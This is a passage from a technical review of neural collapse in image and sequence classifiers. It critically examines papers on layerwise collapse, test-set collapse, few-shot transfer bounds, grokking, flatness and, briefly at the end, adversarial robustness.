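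MNIST is also among the easiest image datasets in common use. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 took until epoch 660 to reach the 0.01 cut-off, and the MLP did not reach it. On CIFAR-100, Rupa could not get ResNet-20 to collapse with any of three optimiser settings.

Zhao and colleagues trained ViTs of a similar depth from scratch on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. The ViTs' best test accuracy was 83.67%, more than four points below that of Papyan and colleagues' CNNs. In the CNNs, more weight decay generally lowered the collapse measures. In the ViTs trained with Adam or AdamW, NC3 fell at first and then rose, and too much weight decay quickly reduced accuracy.

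### Which layers collapse

Collapse in the last layer could build up evenly through the network or happen mostly near the end. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are All Layers Created Equal*, measured it after each block of ResNets, VGG networks, ViTs and Swin transformers. A Swin transformer computes attention within small windows and merges patches as it goes, so its grid gets coarser with depth, as in a CNN. For every pair of classes k and j, they computed

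(σ_k² + σ_j²) / (2‖μ_k − μ_j‖²)

where σ_k² is the average squared distance of class k's features from their mean, and they added up the results to get their version of NC1.

NC1 fell with depth in every family, and the last layers usually reduced it most. In the deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it fell in the early layers, stayed roughly flat in the middle and fell again at the end. In smaller networks such as ResNet18 and the VGGs, each layer reduced NC1 by a roughly constant factor.

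Extra layers on the plateau barely improved accuracy. ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 reached 95.55%, 95.58% and 95.58% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.72% for ResNet18. The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues also implies that any fixed number of final layers collapses as the network gets deeper, which is consistent with the strong collapse at the end of the network, but it does not predict the plateau.

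ResNet layers compressed the classes more than Swin layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but less on ImageNet. ViT-Small and ViT-Base did not get close enough to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 to collapse, though their layers separated the classes better on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the ViTs' failure on CIFAR-10 to too little model complexity, but ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, compared with about 11 million for ResNet18. More likely, ViTs need more data or longer training to fit the images because they lack the built-in assumptions of convolution.

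The comparison between ResNets and Swin transformers also confounds architecture with optimiser, because Zhou and colleagues trained the ResNets on CIFAR with SGD and the Swin transformers with AdamW. The optimiser alone can make a large difference, as in one of Zhao and colleagues' ResNet9 settings, where the final NC1 was four times as high with AdamW as with SGD.

Zhou and colleagues also trained linear probes on each block and found that accuracy rose most where NC1 fell most. For the ImageNet ResNets, they computed NC1 on test images. A low value means that test images of the same class lie close together, so a probe can classify them easily. The link between NC1 and probe accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about collapse on the training set.

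### Noisy labels and noisy images

Zhou and colleagues then trained on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and computed NC1 at each layer, once on the noisy data and once on the clean version. Their memorisation ratio is the clean value divided by the noisy value. When the noise consists of wrong labels, a ratio above 1 means the features cluster more tightly by the training labels than by the true ones.

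With randomly changed labels, the ratio rose towards the last layers. It went above 1 at the end of the ResNets, and deeper ResNets had higher ratios. In the Swin transformers it stayed below 1 in every layer and was lower in deeper models. Linear probes tested on clean images matched this, with greater depth improving the Swin transformers and harming the ResNets. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset labelled by human annotators, with between 9% and 40% of the labels wrong.

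In the ResNets, then, the layers that collapse most also memorise most. Swin transformers may be more robust to wrong labels, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, but their ratio would also be below 1 if the transformers had not yet fitted the wrong labels after 200 epochs. Since ResNets fit CIFAR-10 more easily even with clean labels, we would need the training accuracy on the wrong labels to distinguish these explanations.

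With noise in the images instead of the labels, the effect of depth reversed. The memorisation ratio fell in the early layers, which suggests that they filter out some of the noise, and then rose in later layers. It rose faster in Swin transformers than in ResNets, especially in the deeper Swin transformers. Deeper Swin transformers were also less accurate on clean images, while deeper ResNets were slightly more accurate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that convolutions smooth the noise away early, whereas attention has to find structure in patches damaged by noise.

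## Collapse on the training set without collapse on the test set

A network's features can collapse on its training images but stay spread out on new images from the same source. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports this gap in all 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network tested. It concludes that neural collapse is "primarily an optimization phenomenon" that shows how far the network has fitted the training set and has no clear connection to its performance on new images.

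### What test collapse would mean

Hui and colleagues considered only NC1 and wrote it as a limit. Let h_t(x) be the penultimate features of image x after t steps of training on N labelled images. Train collapse means that there are C distinct points μ_1, …, μ_C such that, for every training image x_i with label y_i,

h_t(x_i) → μ_{y_i} as t → ∞

They defined a weak and a strong version of collapse for new images. In weak test collapse, the features of every new image approach one of the C points, possibly that of a wrong class. In strong test collapse, they approach the point of the most probable class given the image. Each version requires this for every training set size N.

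Strong test collapse is too strict a condition. It requires the features of each test image to approach a point that identifies the image's most probable class, which is the best guess any classifier could make. A classifier based on these points would therefore have the lowest possible test error, which is close to zero for photographs whose content determines the label. This would have to hold even with N = 10 training images. Ten images drawn at random from ten equally common classes include every class only 0.04% of the time, so the network would nearly always have to classify images from classes it had never seen.

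Weak test collapse is compatible with any error rate, since a network could send every test image to the wrong one of the C points. It is still hard to satisfy, because images vary continuously but their features would take only C values. After any finite amount of training, the feature extractor is a continuous function, so a series of images that gradually turns a cat into a dog has features that pass through the space between the two points.

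### Test images in 15 networks

Hui and colleagues measured train collapse with the trace ratio of within-class to between-class spread. For strong test collapse, they computed the same ratio on test images. For weak test collapse, they replaced the class means with the centres found by k-means, which groups points without using labels. Because the strong measure uses the test images' own class means, it would count a class as collapsed even if its test images clustered tightly in the wrong place.

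They trained a VGG11, a DenseNet201 and a ResNet on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The ResNet had 18 layers, or 50 for STL-10. They trained each network without data augmentation for 80,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent on batches of 128 images, about 205 epochs on CIFAR-10. All reached zero training error and a loss below 0.00001.

For the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio on training images approached zero, but neither of the test ratios did. The other networks showed the same gap, and none came close to collapse on test images. Some, such as the VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, did not fully collapse on training images either.

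Other experiments give an idea of the size of the gap. They use the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV), which for two classes with feature variances v_1 and v_2 and means a distance d apart is

V = (v_1 + v_2) / (2d²)

Kothapalli notes that a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) trained on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, had a test CDNV about ten times its training CDNV. Relative to the distance between clusters, the test clusters were therefore about three times as wide as the training clusters. Kothapalli also describes a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 whose test CDNV levelled off near 0.5, with a test accuracy of about 60% for the nearest-class-mean rule. Earlier in training, when the same rule was about 60% accurate on the training images, the training CDNV was also about 0.5. A CNN with 85% test accuracy had a test CDNV of about 0.25. The CDNV of a set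 of images thus seems to track how accurately the network classifies that set, which would make it a poor independent predictor.

Whether test features count as collapsed depends on the cut-off. Kothapalli points out that the test NC1 values Hui and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 are about as low as the training values of a ResNet152 on ImageNet, which other researchers call collapsed. The comparison is rough, because Papyan and colleagues used a different formula for NC1.

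The gap between training and test collapse also appears only after long training. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained for a standard number of steps on bird photographs or celebrity faces did not collapse strongly. After the first few epochs, its NC1 on training images stayed roughly constant and close to its NC1 on held-out images.

Hui and colleagues then varied the size of the training set, training the ResNet18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the VGG11 on subsets of FashionMNIST. They stopped each run when the loss reached 0.000001. With more training images, the test features clustered more tightly and the training features less tightly. They present this as a case where train collapse and test performance move in opposite directions. But the amount of data affects both, since extra images improve generalisation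 and make the training features harder to collapse. The experiment does not show that a less collapsed network generalises better when trained on the same data.

### Two networks with identical decisions

Hui and colleagues also gave a construction in which collapse does not depend on test accuracy. They extend any trained network f with layers that turn its class scores into a vector with a 1 for the highest-scoring class and 0 for the rest. This vector serves as the penultimate features of the extended network f′, whose last layer picks the class with the 1.

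Two ordinary layers can do the conversion. With scores s_1, …, s_C and a large constant K, compute for each class i

u_i = max(0, 1 − Σ max(0, 1 − K(s_i − s_j)))

where the sum runs over the other classes j. Suppose the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0, and K is 10. The first class leads by 0.5 and 2, so both inner terms are zero and u_1 is 1. The second class trails the first by 0.5, which gives an inner term of 1 + 5 = 6, so u_2 is 0, and u_3 is 0 for the same reason. The result is exact whenever the winner leads by at least 1/K, so a large enough K handles all but near-ties.

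The networks f and f′ give the same labels, so they have the same test accuracy. The test features of f are spread out, while those of f′ take only C values, which is weak test collapse. If f also labels all its training images correctly, f′ is perfectly collapsed on the training set. Its class means are then (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on. If the classes are balanced, these means form an exact simplex ETF after the global mean is subtracted.

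Test error depends only on the label a network gives each image, whereas collapse depends on how the network represents the image internally. The same labelling function can come with or without collapse, so neither test accuracy nor the degree of collapse determines the other without assumptions about how training works.

The construction does not show whether, among networks produced by ordinary training, the more collapsed ones tend to be more accurate. Two practical cases suggest that these networks do not need collapse to be accurate either. Hui and colleagues cite networks that train for less than one epoch on a very large dataset. These never fit their training set, so they do not collapse, yet they can match the test performance of networks trained to zero error. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) roughly reverses the construction of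 f′ by removing the final layers, which mainly compressed the classes, partway through training. With a small new classifier in their place, accuracy stayed comparable to the full network's.

### Collapsed features on a new task

Collapse could still affect how useful a network's features are for other tasks. Hui and colleagues give a simple example in which it does harm. A network is trained to distinguish two superclasses, each made up of five of the ten original classes. If it collapses on test images, it maps every image to one of two points, one per superclass. A classifier that uses these features to predict the original class must then give the same answer for all five classes in a superclass, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

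Real networks do not fully collapse on test images, so the 20% ceiling does not strictly apply to them. To test whether a milder version of the effect occurs, Hui and colleagues pre-trained networks on superclasses, saved them at several points during training, and fine-tuned each saved network on the finer classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 3 hidden layers of 1,024 units | ResNet18 |
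| Pre-training task | odd or even digit | object or animal (4 classes each) |
| Pre-training images | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| New task | 10 digits | 8 original classes |
| Images for fine-tuning | 500 | 10,000 |
| Test images for the new task | 100 | 2,000 |

On both datasets, the saved networks with stronger train collapse reached lower accuracy on the new task.

Hui and colleagues' more collapsed networks had also trained for longer on the superclasses, so the design confounds collapse with training time, as did the original experiments by Papyan and colleagues. Hui and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers because linear probes gave much worse results, so the experiment measures how good a starting point the network is more than how good its frozen features are. The MNIST result rests on 100 test images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about three points. Hui and colleagues also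 reported the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates, which inflates all the results somewhat.

Superclasses are also close to a worst case, since the new task consists entirely of distinctions that training on the old labels pushed the network to ignore. But larger experiments show a similar pattern. According to Kothapalli, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) found that networks that collapsed more on ImageNet did worse on other datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of flower photographs.

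### The case for collapse in few-shot learning

Few-shot learning means learning new classes from a handful of labelled images each, usually with a network already trained on other classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse explains why this works. Tight clusters are easy to learn from few examples because even one or two images give a good estimate of the class mean.

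Their argument starts from the CDNV of the training images. They proved that, with high probability, the CDNV of new images from the same two classes is at most

(V_train + B)(1 + A)²

where A and B typically shrink like one over the square root of the number of images per class. They then bounded the average CDNV between two *new* classes by the average between the source classes (the ones the network trained on), plus terms that shrink as the number of source classes grows. Finally, if a network must tell k new classes apart from s labelled images of each, the error of the nearest-class-mean rule is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/s), where V is the CDNV of the new classes.

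This chain holds only if there are many source classes with many images in each. The source and new classes must also be drawn at random from the same pool, so the chain does not cover transfer from everyday photographs to medical scans. The network must also keep the means of all classes in the pool apart, including classes it has never seen, because A, B and the other extra terms grow as the means get closer.

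The bound's constants are also large. For five new classes with five labelled images each, the error bound is about 77V, so it falls below 100% only if V is less than 0.013. Guaranteeing an error of at most 25% would require a V of about 0.003.

Galanti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets and plain CNNs on 5 to 60 source classes. They then froze the features, fitted a linear classifier by ridge regression to five new classes at a time, and averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks. On Mini-ImageNet, the best version of their method reached 61.3% with one labelled image per class and 74.7% with five, where chance is 20%. During training, CDNV fell on new images of the source classes. Training on more source classes lowered CDNV on the new classes and improved few-shot accuracy.

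The same experiments show why collapse on the training set is the wrong measure for predicting transfer. More source classes make the training task harder, so the networks that did best on new classes tended to have higher CDNV on the source classes. Less collapse on the training set therefore went with better transfer, as Hui and colleagues found in their experiments. Shorter training also helped. To avoid overfitting to the source classes, Galanti and colleagues picked a network from the first 60 epochs instead of averaging over epochs 90 to 100, and few-shot accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.7 points on all three benchmarks in their comparison.

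Part of the disagreement with Hui and colleagues is about definitions. Galanti and colleagues show that the spread on new images becomes small as the number of training images grows, whereas test collapse as Hui and colleagues define it must occur at any fixed number. A moderate CDNV on new classes can be useful for few-shot learning without being close to collapse, and in most of Galanti and colleagues' experiments it stayed well above the CDNV on the source classes. Kothapalli separately objects that a bound relying on train collapse does not explain why Zhu and colleagues' ResNet18s, which all collapsed on the training set, differed in test accuracy depending on the optimiser.

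Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, revised their own argument. They noted that the old bound can be infinite when the few-shot error is small. If the pool contains infinitely many classes and the features are bounded, some class means must lie arbitrarily close together, and dividing by the squared distance between them makes the average CDNV blow up. They stopped claiming that collapse itself carries over to new classes and bounded the few-shot error directly. The new bound still contains the CDNV on the source training images, plus a term roughly proportional to

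s²/√m + 1/√l

for m images in each of l source classes, multiplied by factors for the size of the network's weights and the number of new classes. With s = 5 and m = 625, the first part alone is already 1. Galanti and colleagues call the bounds typically loose and offer them as a proof of concept.

### Directional collapse

The CDNV includes spread in every direction, but when the means of two classes are known, only spread along the line between them can cause errors under the nearest-class-mean rule. The rule misclassifies an image of class 1 only if its features, measured along that line, are more than halfway to the mean of class 2.

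Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, built their analysis on this point. Let u be the unit vector from the mean of class 1 to the mean of class 2, d the distance between the means and Σ_1 the covariance of the features in class 1. The directional CDNV is

Ṽ = uᵀ Σ_1 u / d²

The variance along the line is d²Ṽ, and an error requires a deviation from the mean of at least d/2. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, gives an error probability of at most 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ), which is below 4Ṽ. No bound that uses only the variance can replace the 4 with a smaller constant.

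Suppose d is 1 and the features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 501 directions. The directional CDNV is 0.01, so the error is below 4%. The total variance of each class is about 5, so the ordinary CDNV is also about 5, which would suggest that the classes are poorly separated.

The spread in the other directions does matter when the class means are estimated from a few images, because it makes the estimates noisy. Luthra and colleagues therefore add a correction that depends on the ordinary CDNV and shrinks with more labelled images. In this example the correction still exceeds 1 with 500 images per class, so a small directional CDNV alone does not guarantee good few-shot accuracy.

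Luthra and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They trained ResNets and a ViT-Base on Mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs with four such methods. The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13 on both training and test images. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. When they tested pre-trained networks on telling two random Mini-ImageNet classes apart, their bound closely followed the measured error and dropped below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, at moderate numbers of labelled images. The bound adds a term for each competing class, so two-class tasks are its easiest case. With five classes and a directional CDNV of 0.13, the leading term alone would be about 2.

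Directional collapse also explains how one network can serve several tasks. Luthra and colleagues proved that if two independent labellings of the same images, such as shape and colour, both have a small directional CDNV, the lines that separate their classes must be nearly perpendicular. They confirmed this with a ResNet-18 trained on synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size. Training without labels gives a network no incentive to discard any of these directions. The odd-or-even labels that Hui and colleagues used did create such an incentive, because they did not reward telling a 3 from a 5.

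Nobody in this debate has measured the directional CDNV of the supervised networks that failed to collapse on test images. Hui and colleagues used a ratio that counts spread in every direction, so their results cannot show how much of the remaining spread lies along the lines between class means, where it could cause errors.

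## Networks that generalise without collapse

Comparing the same network at different points in training cannot show whether collapse improves accuracy, because collapse increases with training time. Two kinds of experiment avoid this problem. Some researchers study training runs in which accuracy on new data rises only long after the network has fitted its training set, and check whether collapse occurs with the fitting or with the later rise in accuracy. Others add a penalty to the loss that keeps the features from collapsing, and check whether accuracy falls.

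### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) found it in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. In one task, the network was trained on half of all divisions modulo 97, with each number represented as an unrelated symbol, and had to predict the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

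The long delay appears when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves stay close together.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking on images, text and molecules. They attribute it to the size of the weights. The training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but the test loss is low only for a middle range of weight sizes. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training set at once and generalise only later, when its weights have shrunk.

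Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used this delay to test collapse. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with three random seeds, and tracked NCC, a collapse measure that sums over all pairs of classes the same ratio of spread to squared distance as the CDNV. NCC began to fall while the network was still only memorising, and fell sharply when generalisation began. Relative flatness stayed high until near the start of generalisation, then dropped. They concluded that flatness is the better signal of generalisation, but two measures falling together do not show which one matters, so they also intervened in training.

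### Suppressing collapse in a ResNet-18

To prevent collapse, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

cross-entropy − λ × NCC

Minimising this loss favours spreading out each class and moving the class means closer together. With λ = 0.001, NCC dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the 250 epochs, and the angles between class means drifted away from those of a simplex ETF. With or without the penalty, the network fitted its training set, reached about 78% accuracy on held-out images and had similar relative flatness.

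One such network refutes the claim that good accuracy requires collapse, at least at this level of accuracy. But 78% is low for CIFAR-10. Papyan and colleagues' ResNet, also trained without data augmentation, reached 89.44%. Han and colleagues used no weight decay, and their network was the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first residual block.

They also trained a version of the network suited to small images, with data augmentation, and it reached 94% accuracy. In this setup, the penalty no longer raised NCC at λ = 0.001, and training became unstable at λ = 0.01, so they have not shown an uncollapsed network at 94%. Even in the original setting, only one penalty strength worked as intended. At λ = 0.01 accuracy fell to about 10% around epoch 70, and below 0.001 the penalty had almost no effect.

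NCC also includes spread in every direction, even though at least 503 of a ResNet-18's 512 directions cannot affect the choice between ten classes. Training that rewards a higher NCC can put the extra spread there. This cannot be the whole effect, because the changed angles show that the class means moved too. But the network may have stayed fairly collapsed along the directions that decide the class. Measuring the directional CDNV would show whether it did.

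Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, applied the same penalty to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to test whether their magnitude potential ratio depends on collapse. The ratio compares how well the training images of one class cover a given image with how well the whole training set covers it. It followed nearly the same course during training with and without the penalty, but the two runs also differed in other ways.

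| | Standard run | Run with collapse penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 400 | 250 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Held-out images | official test set of 10,000 | 10,000 taken from the training set |
| Weight updates (batches of 64) | about 312,500 | about 156,250 |
| Test accuracy | not stated | not stated |
| NC values | not stated | not stated |

This comparison includes no accuracies or NC values, so we cannot tell from it whether the penalised network generalised equally well or how far the penalty suppressed collapse. Torkamani and colleagues also computed their ratio from the class scores, while the penalty acts on the penultimate features. Any spread that the penalty added in directions the last layer ignores would not show up in the scores, and this alone could make the two runs look alike. The best evidence on accuracy is still Han and colleagues' own pair of runs, at 78%.

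### Relative flatness

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Researchers have long suspected that flat solutions generalise better, but the obvious measure of flatness, the second derivatives of the loss, depends on how the weights are scaled. If we double all the penultimate features and halve the weights of the last layer, the network computes exactly the same scores, but the second derivatives with respect to those weights become four times as large. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts how this kind of rescaling can make a network look arbitrarily sharp without changing what it computes, and how researchers developed invariant measures in response.

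Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, is one of these. For the last layer it is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ Tr(H_st)

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes s and t, including s = t, and H_st holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weight vectors w_s and w_t. In the example, the inner products fall by a factor of four and the second derivatives rise by the same factor, so κ stays the same. Despite the name, a *low* κ means a flat solution.

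With cross-entropy, Han and colleagues compute it from a simpler expression, an upper bound on κ. For one image with features h and class probabilities p_c, it is

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σ p_c²)

The last factor measures how unsure the network is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 − 1/C when all C classes are equally likely. If the right class has probability 1 − ε for a small ε, the factor is about 2ε and the cross-entropy is about ε. So in a network that fits its training images well, relative flatness is roughly twice the training loss times the squared sizes of the weights and features.

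The measure is therefore not invariant to every rescaling. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, doubling the last layer's weights raises that probability to about 0.9999. ‖W‖² becomes four times as large, but the uncertainty factor shrinks about 97-fold, so the measure falls to about 1/24 of its value, although no predicted class has changed. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) raises the same objection, that relative flatness changes with confidence and scale.

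### Collapse as one route to flatness

Han and colleagues proved that collapse leads to low κ under certain assumptions. All four NC properties must hold exactly. Each centred class mean has length M, and each weight vector is a times its centred class mean. With δ = M²C/(C − 1), the result is

κ ≤ a² C³ M⁴ e^(−aδ) / (1 + (C − 1)e^(−aδ))²

The proof uses the fact that, under collapse, the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by aδ. This gap determines the class probabilities and therefore the uncertainty factor. The rest of the expression is the size of the weights and features.

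For ten classes, M = 1 and perfectly collapsed features, the bound is 111 at a = 2, 90 at a = 5, 1.5 at a = 10 and 0.00009 at a = 20. Han and colleagues state that the loss can remain sharp under perfect collapse. Collapse leads to flatness only because training with cross-entropy keeps increasing a, which lowers the loss further.

The theorem also assumes that no class mean is longer than M, which Han and colleagues call a mild condition. But the average squared length of the class means is M² + ‖μ_G‖², so the condition holds only if the global mean μ_G is zero. A ResNet-18 violates it because its penultimate features are never negative. Replacing one factor of M² with the largest squared length of a class mean gives a valid bound that still shrinks exponentially in a.

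Han and colleagues interpret collapse as one way to reach a flat solution, and think flatness is more directly tied to generalisation. This would explain why collapse and good accuracy often occur together, even though their penalised ResNet-18 had good accuracy without collapse. But the symmetry of collapse has little to do with why the bound shrinks. Any network that classifies all its training images correctly gets a κ close to zero if we scale up its last layer far enough. That includes a network fitted to random labels, so a low κ cannot guarantee good accuracy either.

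Han and colleagues accept that flatness alone is not enough. The theory behind the measure also requires that labels stay constant under small changes in the features, and that the training features represent those of new data well. They estimated the second property in their modular arithmetic runs and found that it improved as held-out accuracy began to rise.

### Is flatness necessary?

To test whether networks need flat solutions, Han and colleagues subtracted a multiple of κ from the loss, which pushes training towards sharp solutions. The weights grew out of control, so the researchers also fixed the feature length at 1 and capped ‖W‖ at 50 for the ResNet-18, 150 for a small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) and 30 for two language models fine-tuned to rate the sentiment of sentences. All four networks still fitted their training sets, but validation accuracy fell.

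| Network and data | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | κ with penalty | Largest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet-100 | 42–43% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

The last column follows from the expression for κ. With features of length 1, κ cannot exceed the squared cap times 1 − 1/C. The two image networks came within 2% of this maximum, which is only possible if their class probabilities were almost uniform. In the ResNet-18, a κ of 2,210 corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 for the top class if the other nine share the rest equally. Han and colleagues halved the scores when computing the penalty, which makes the probabilities more uniform. The penalty worked by keeping the networks' predictions extremely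 uncertain, and this uncertainty, rather than sharpness itself, may explain the lower accuracy.

When Han and colleagues removed the penalty from the ResNet-18 after 200 epochs, κ fell to 1.91 and accuracy recovered to about 78%, a delayed rise that resembles grokking. But at the same time they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, added weight decay and stopped fixing the feature length, so the recovery cannot be attributed to flatness alone.

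Some of their other runs suggest that flatness is not necessary for generalisation. With a penalty ten times weaker, κ stayed high, but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a cap of 20 instead of 50, κ also stayed high, and accuracy was about 75%. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* repeated the experiments on vision, language and modular arithmetic, and reports that sharp solutions often generalise and flat ones sometimes do not. It accepts that relative flatness can fall as generalisation begins, but not that flatness causes generalisation to begin.

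Han and colleagues' evidence therefore supports one claim in their title, that collapse is unnecessary, better than the other, that flatness is necessary. A single network that generalises without collapse can show that collapse is unnecessary, and they produced one, although its accuracy was modest and their measure of collapse includes harmless spread. Showing that flatness is necessary would require that no sharp network generalises well, but their weaker penalties produced sharp networks that nearly matched the baseline.

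### Shrinking within-class variance on MNIST

In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that grokking happens when the features of each class contract, and that this contraction is part of neural collapse.

Their argument has three steps. The first bounds the test error by the spread of features on *new* images. With all features scaled so that the longest has length 1, let v_c be the average squared distance of class c's features from their mean, and m_ck the distance from that mean to the boundary with class k (zero if the mean is on the wrong side). For balanced classes, the error is at most the average over c of

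Σ 1/(1 + m_ck²/v_c)

where the sum runs over the other classes k. With ten classes and every m equal to 0.5, a variance of 0.01 gives a bound of 35%, and a variance of 0.001 gives 3.6%.

The second step bounds the gap between the variance on new images and on training images. The bound is roughly a factor for the size and complexity of the weights, divided by the square root of the number of images per class. That factor must sometimes be very large, because Zhu and colleagues' networks also collapsed on random labels, where the variance on new images cannot have shrunk in the same way.

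Collapse can lag behind fitting because weight decay only gradually balances the last two weight matrices. Once they are balanced, images of the same class that get nearly the same scores must also have nearly the same penultimate features. Gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ fits the training set after about 1/η steps, but the within-class variance is guaranteed to be small only after about 1/(λη) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Weakening weight decay tenfold makes this second period ten times longer.

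This theorem covers fully connected networks with a very wide first layer, squared error and a smooth activation function. It gives only an upper bound on the time the features take to contract, so they may contract earlier.

Sakamoto and Sato tested the account on a four-layer fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST images, with starting weights eight times their usual size, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They tracked RNC1, the within-class variance on the training images divided by the squared length of the longest feature vector. RNC1 fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Results on FashionMNIST were similar.

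Their convolutional network and vision transformer did not grok. When the CNN first fitted the training images, its features were already well clustered, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. With a weight decay of 0.1, RNC1 kept falling after that and test accuracy improved a little more, as in most of the networks that Papyan and colleagues trained.

The one-layer transformer fits this account less well. RNC1 did not track test accuracy, whereas NC1 fell as accuracy rose. Sakamoto and Sato explain that RNC1 ignores the distance between classes and is low even if all features are at a single point. Their bound does include that distance, through m. But they had preferred RNC1 to NC1 because it leaves out class separation, so they chose the measure that explains the transformer only after seeing the result.

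### Necessity and mechanism

The two papers are consistent. Sakamoto and Sato show that small within-class variance on new images, together with well-placed class means, is *sufficient* for low test error. A network can also have low error with large variance if most of the spread lies in directions that do not affect the scores. Their proof starts from the variance in the relevant direction and replaces it with the total variance, which is larger, so their bound does not rule out cases like Han and colleagues' ResNet-18.

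They do differ on timing. Han and colleagues saw collapse begin before generalisation, while Sakamoto and Sato saw the two arrive together. Sakamoto and Sato attribute the difference to the measures used. NCC also falls when the class means move apart, which happens as soon as the network fits its training set, whereas RNC1 measures only the spread within classes. Their explanation is plausible, but neither group has computed RNC1 for Han and colleagues' runs.

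The tasks also differ. Han and colleagues observed natural grokking only in modular arithmetic, which Sakamoto and Sato left out because they consider it closer to regression than to classification. The geometry may well be different in modular arithmetic. In a simplex ETF all classes are equally far apart, but when Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay along a circle on which each step adds 8. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar, so an account that fits MNIST need not fit arithmetic.

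Sakamoto and Sato also varied only the weight decay, which affects every layer and the size of the weights as well as collapse. A direct test would add Han and colleagues' collapse penalty to the MNIST network. If test accuracy still jumped while RNC1 stayed high, shrinking variance could not have caused the jump.

The closest existing experiment controls the number of directions in use in the hidden layers. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, found that this number fell before grokking in every setting tested, all of them arithmetic or permutation tasks. Adding a loss term that controls the number changed when grokking occurred, and in several settings made it occur up to 52 times sooner. Changing the geometry of the features can therefore change when a network generalises, but using fewer directions is not the same as neural collapse, which would require 96 directions for 97 classes.

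## Collapse and stability under adversarial, corrupted and subgroup-shifted inputs

A collapsed network gives every training image of a class nearly the same features, but a barely visible change to the pixels can give an image the features of another class. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in convolutional networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They also trained networks to resist such changes, and one method led to collapse while another did not. Collapse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

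### Attacks on a collapsed network

Su and colleagues trained a VGG11 and a PreActResNet18 (a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution instead of after it) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network trained for 400 epochs, well past zero training error, in three independent runs. They then attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ loss))

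The gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. Π then keeps each value within ε of the original. PGD with α = 2/255, ε = 8/255 and ten steps reduced the accuracy of the standard networks to 0%, while changing no colour value by more than about 3% of its range.

This is compatible with the robustness gain that Papyan and colleagues reported, because their average DeepFool score can rise while a 3% change is still enough to alter the prediction for every image.

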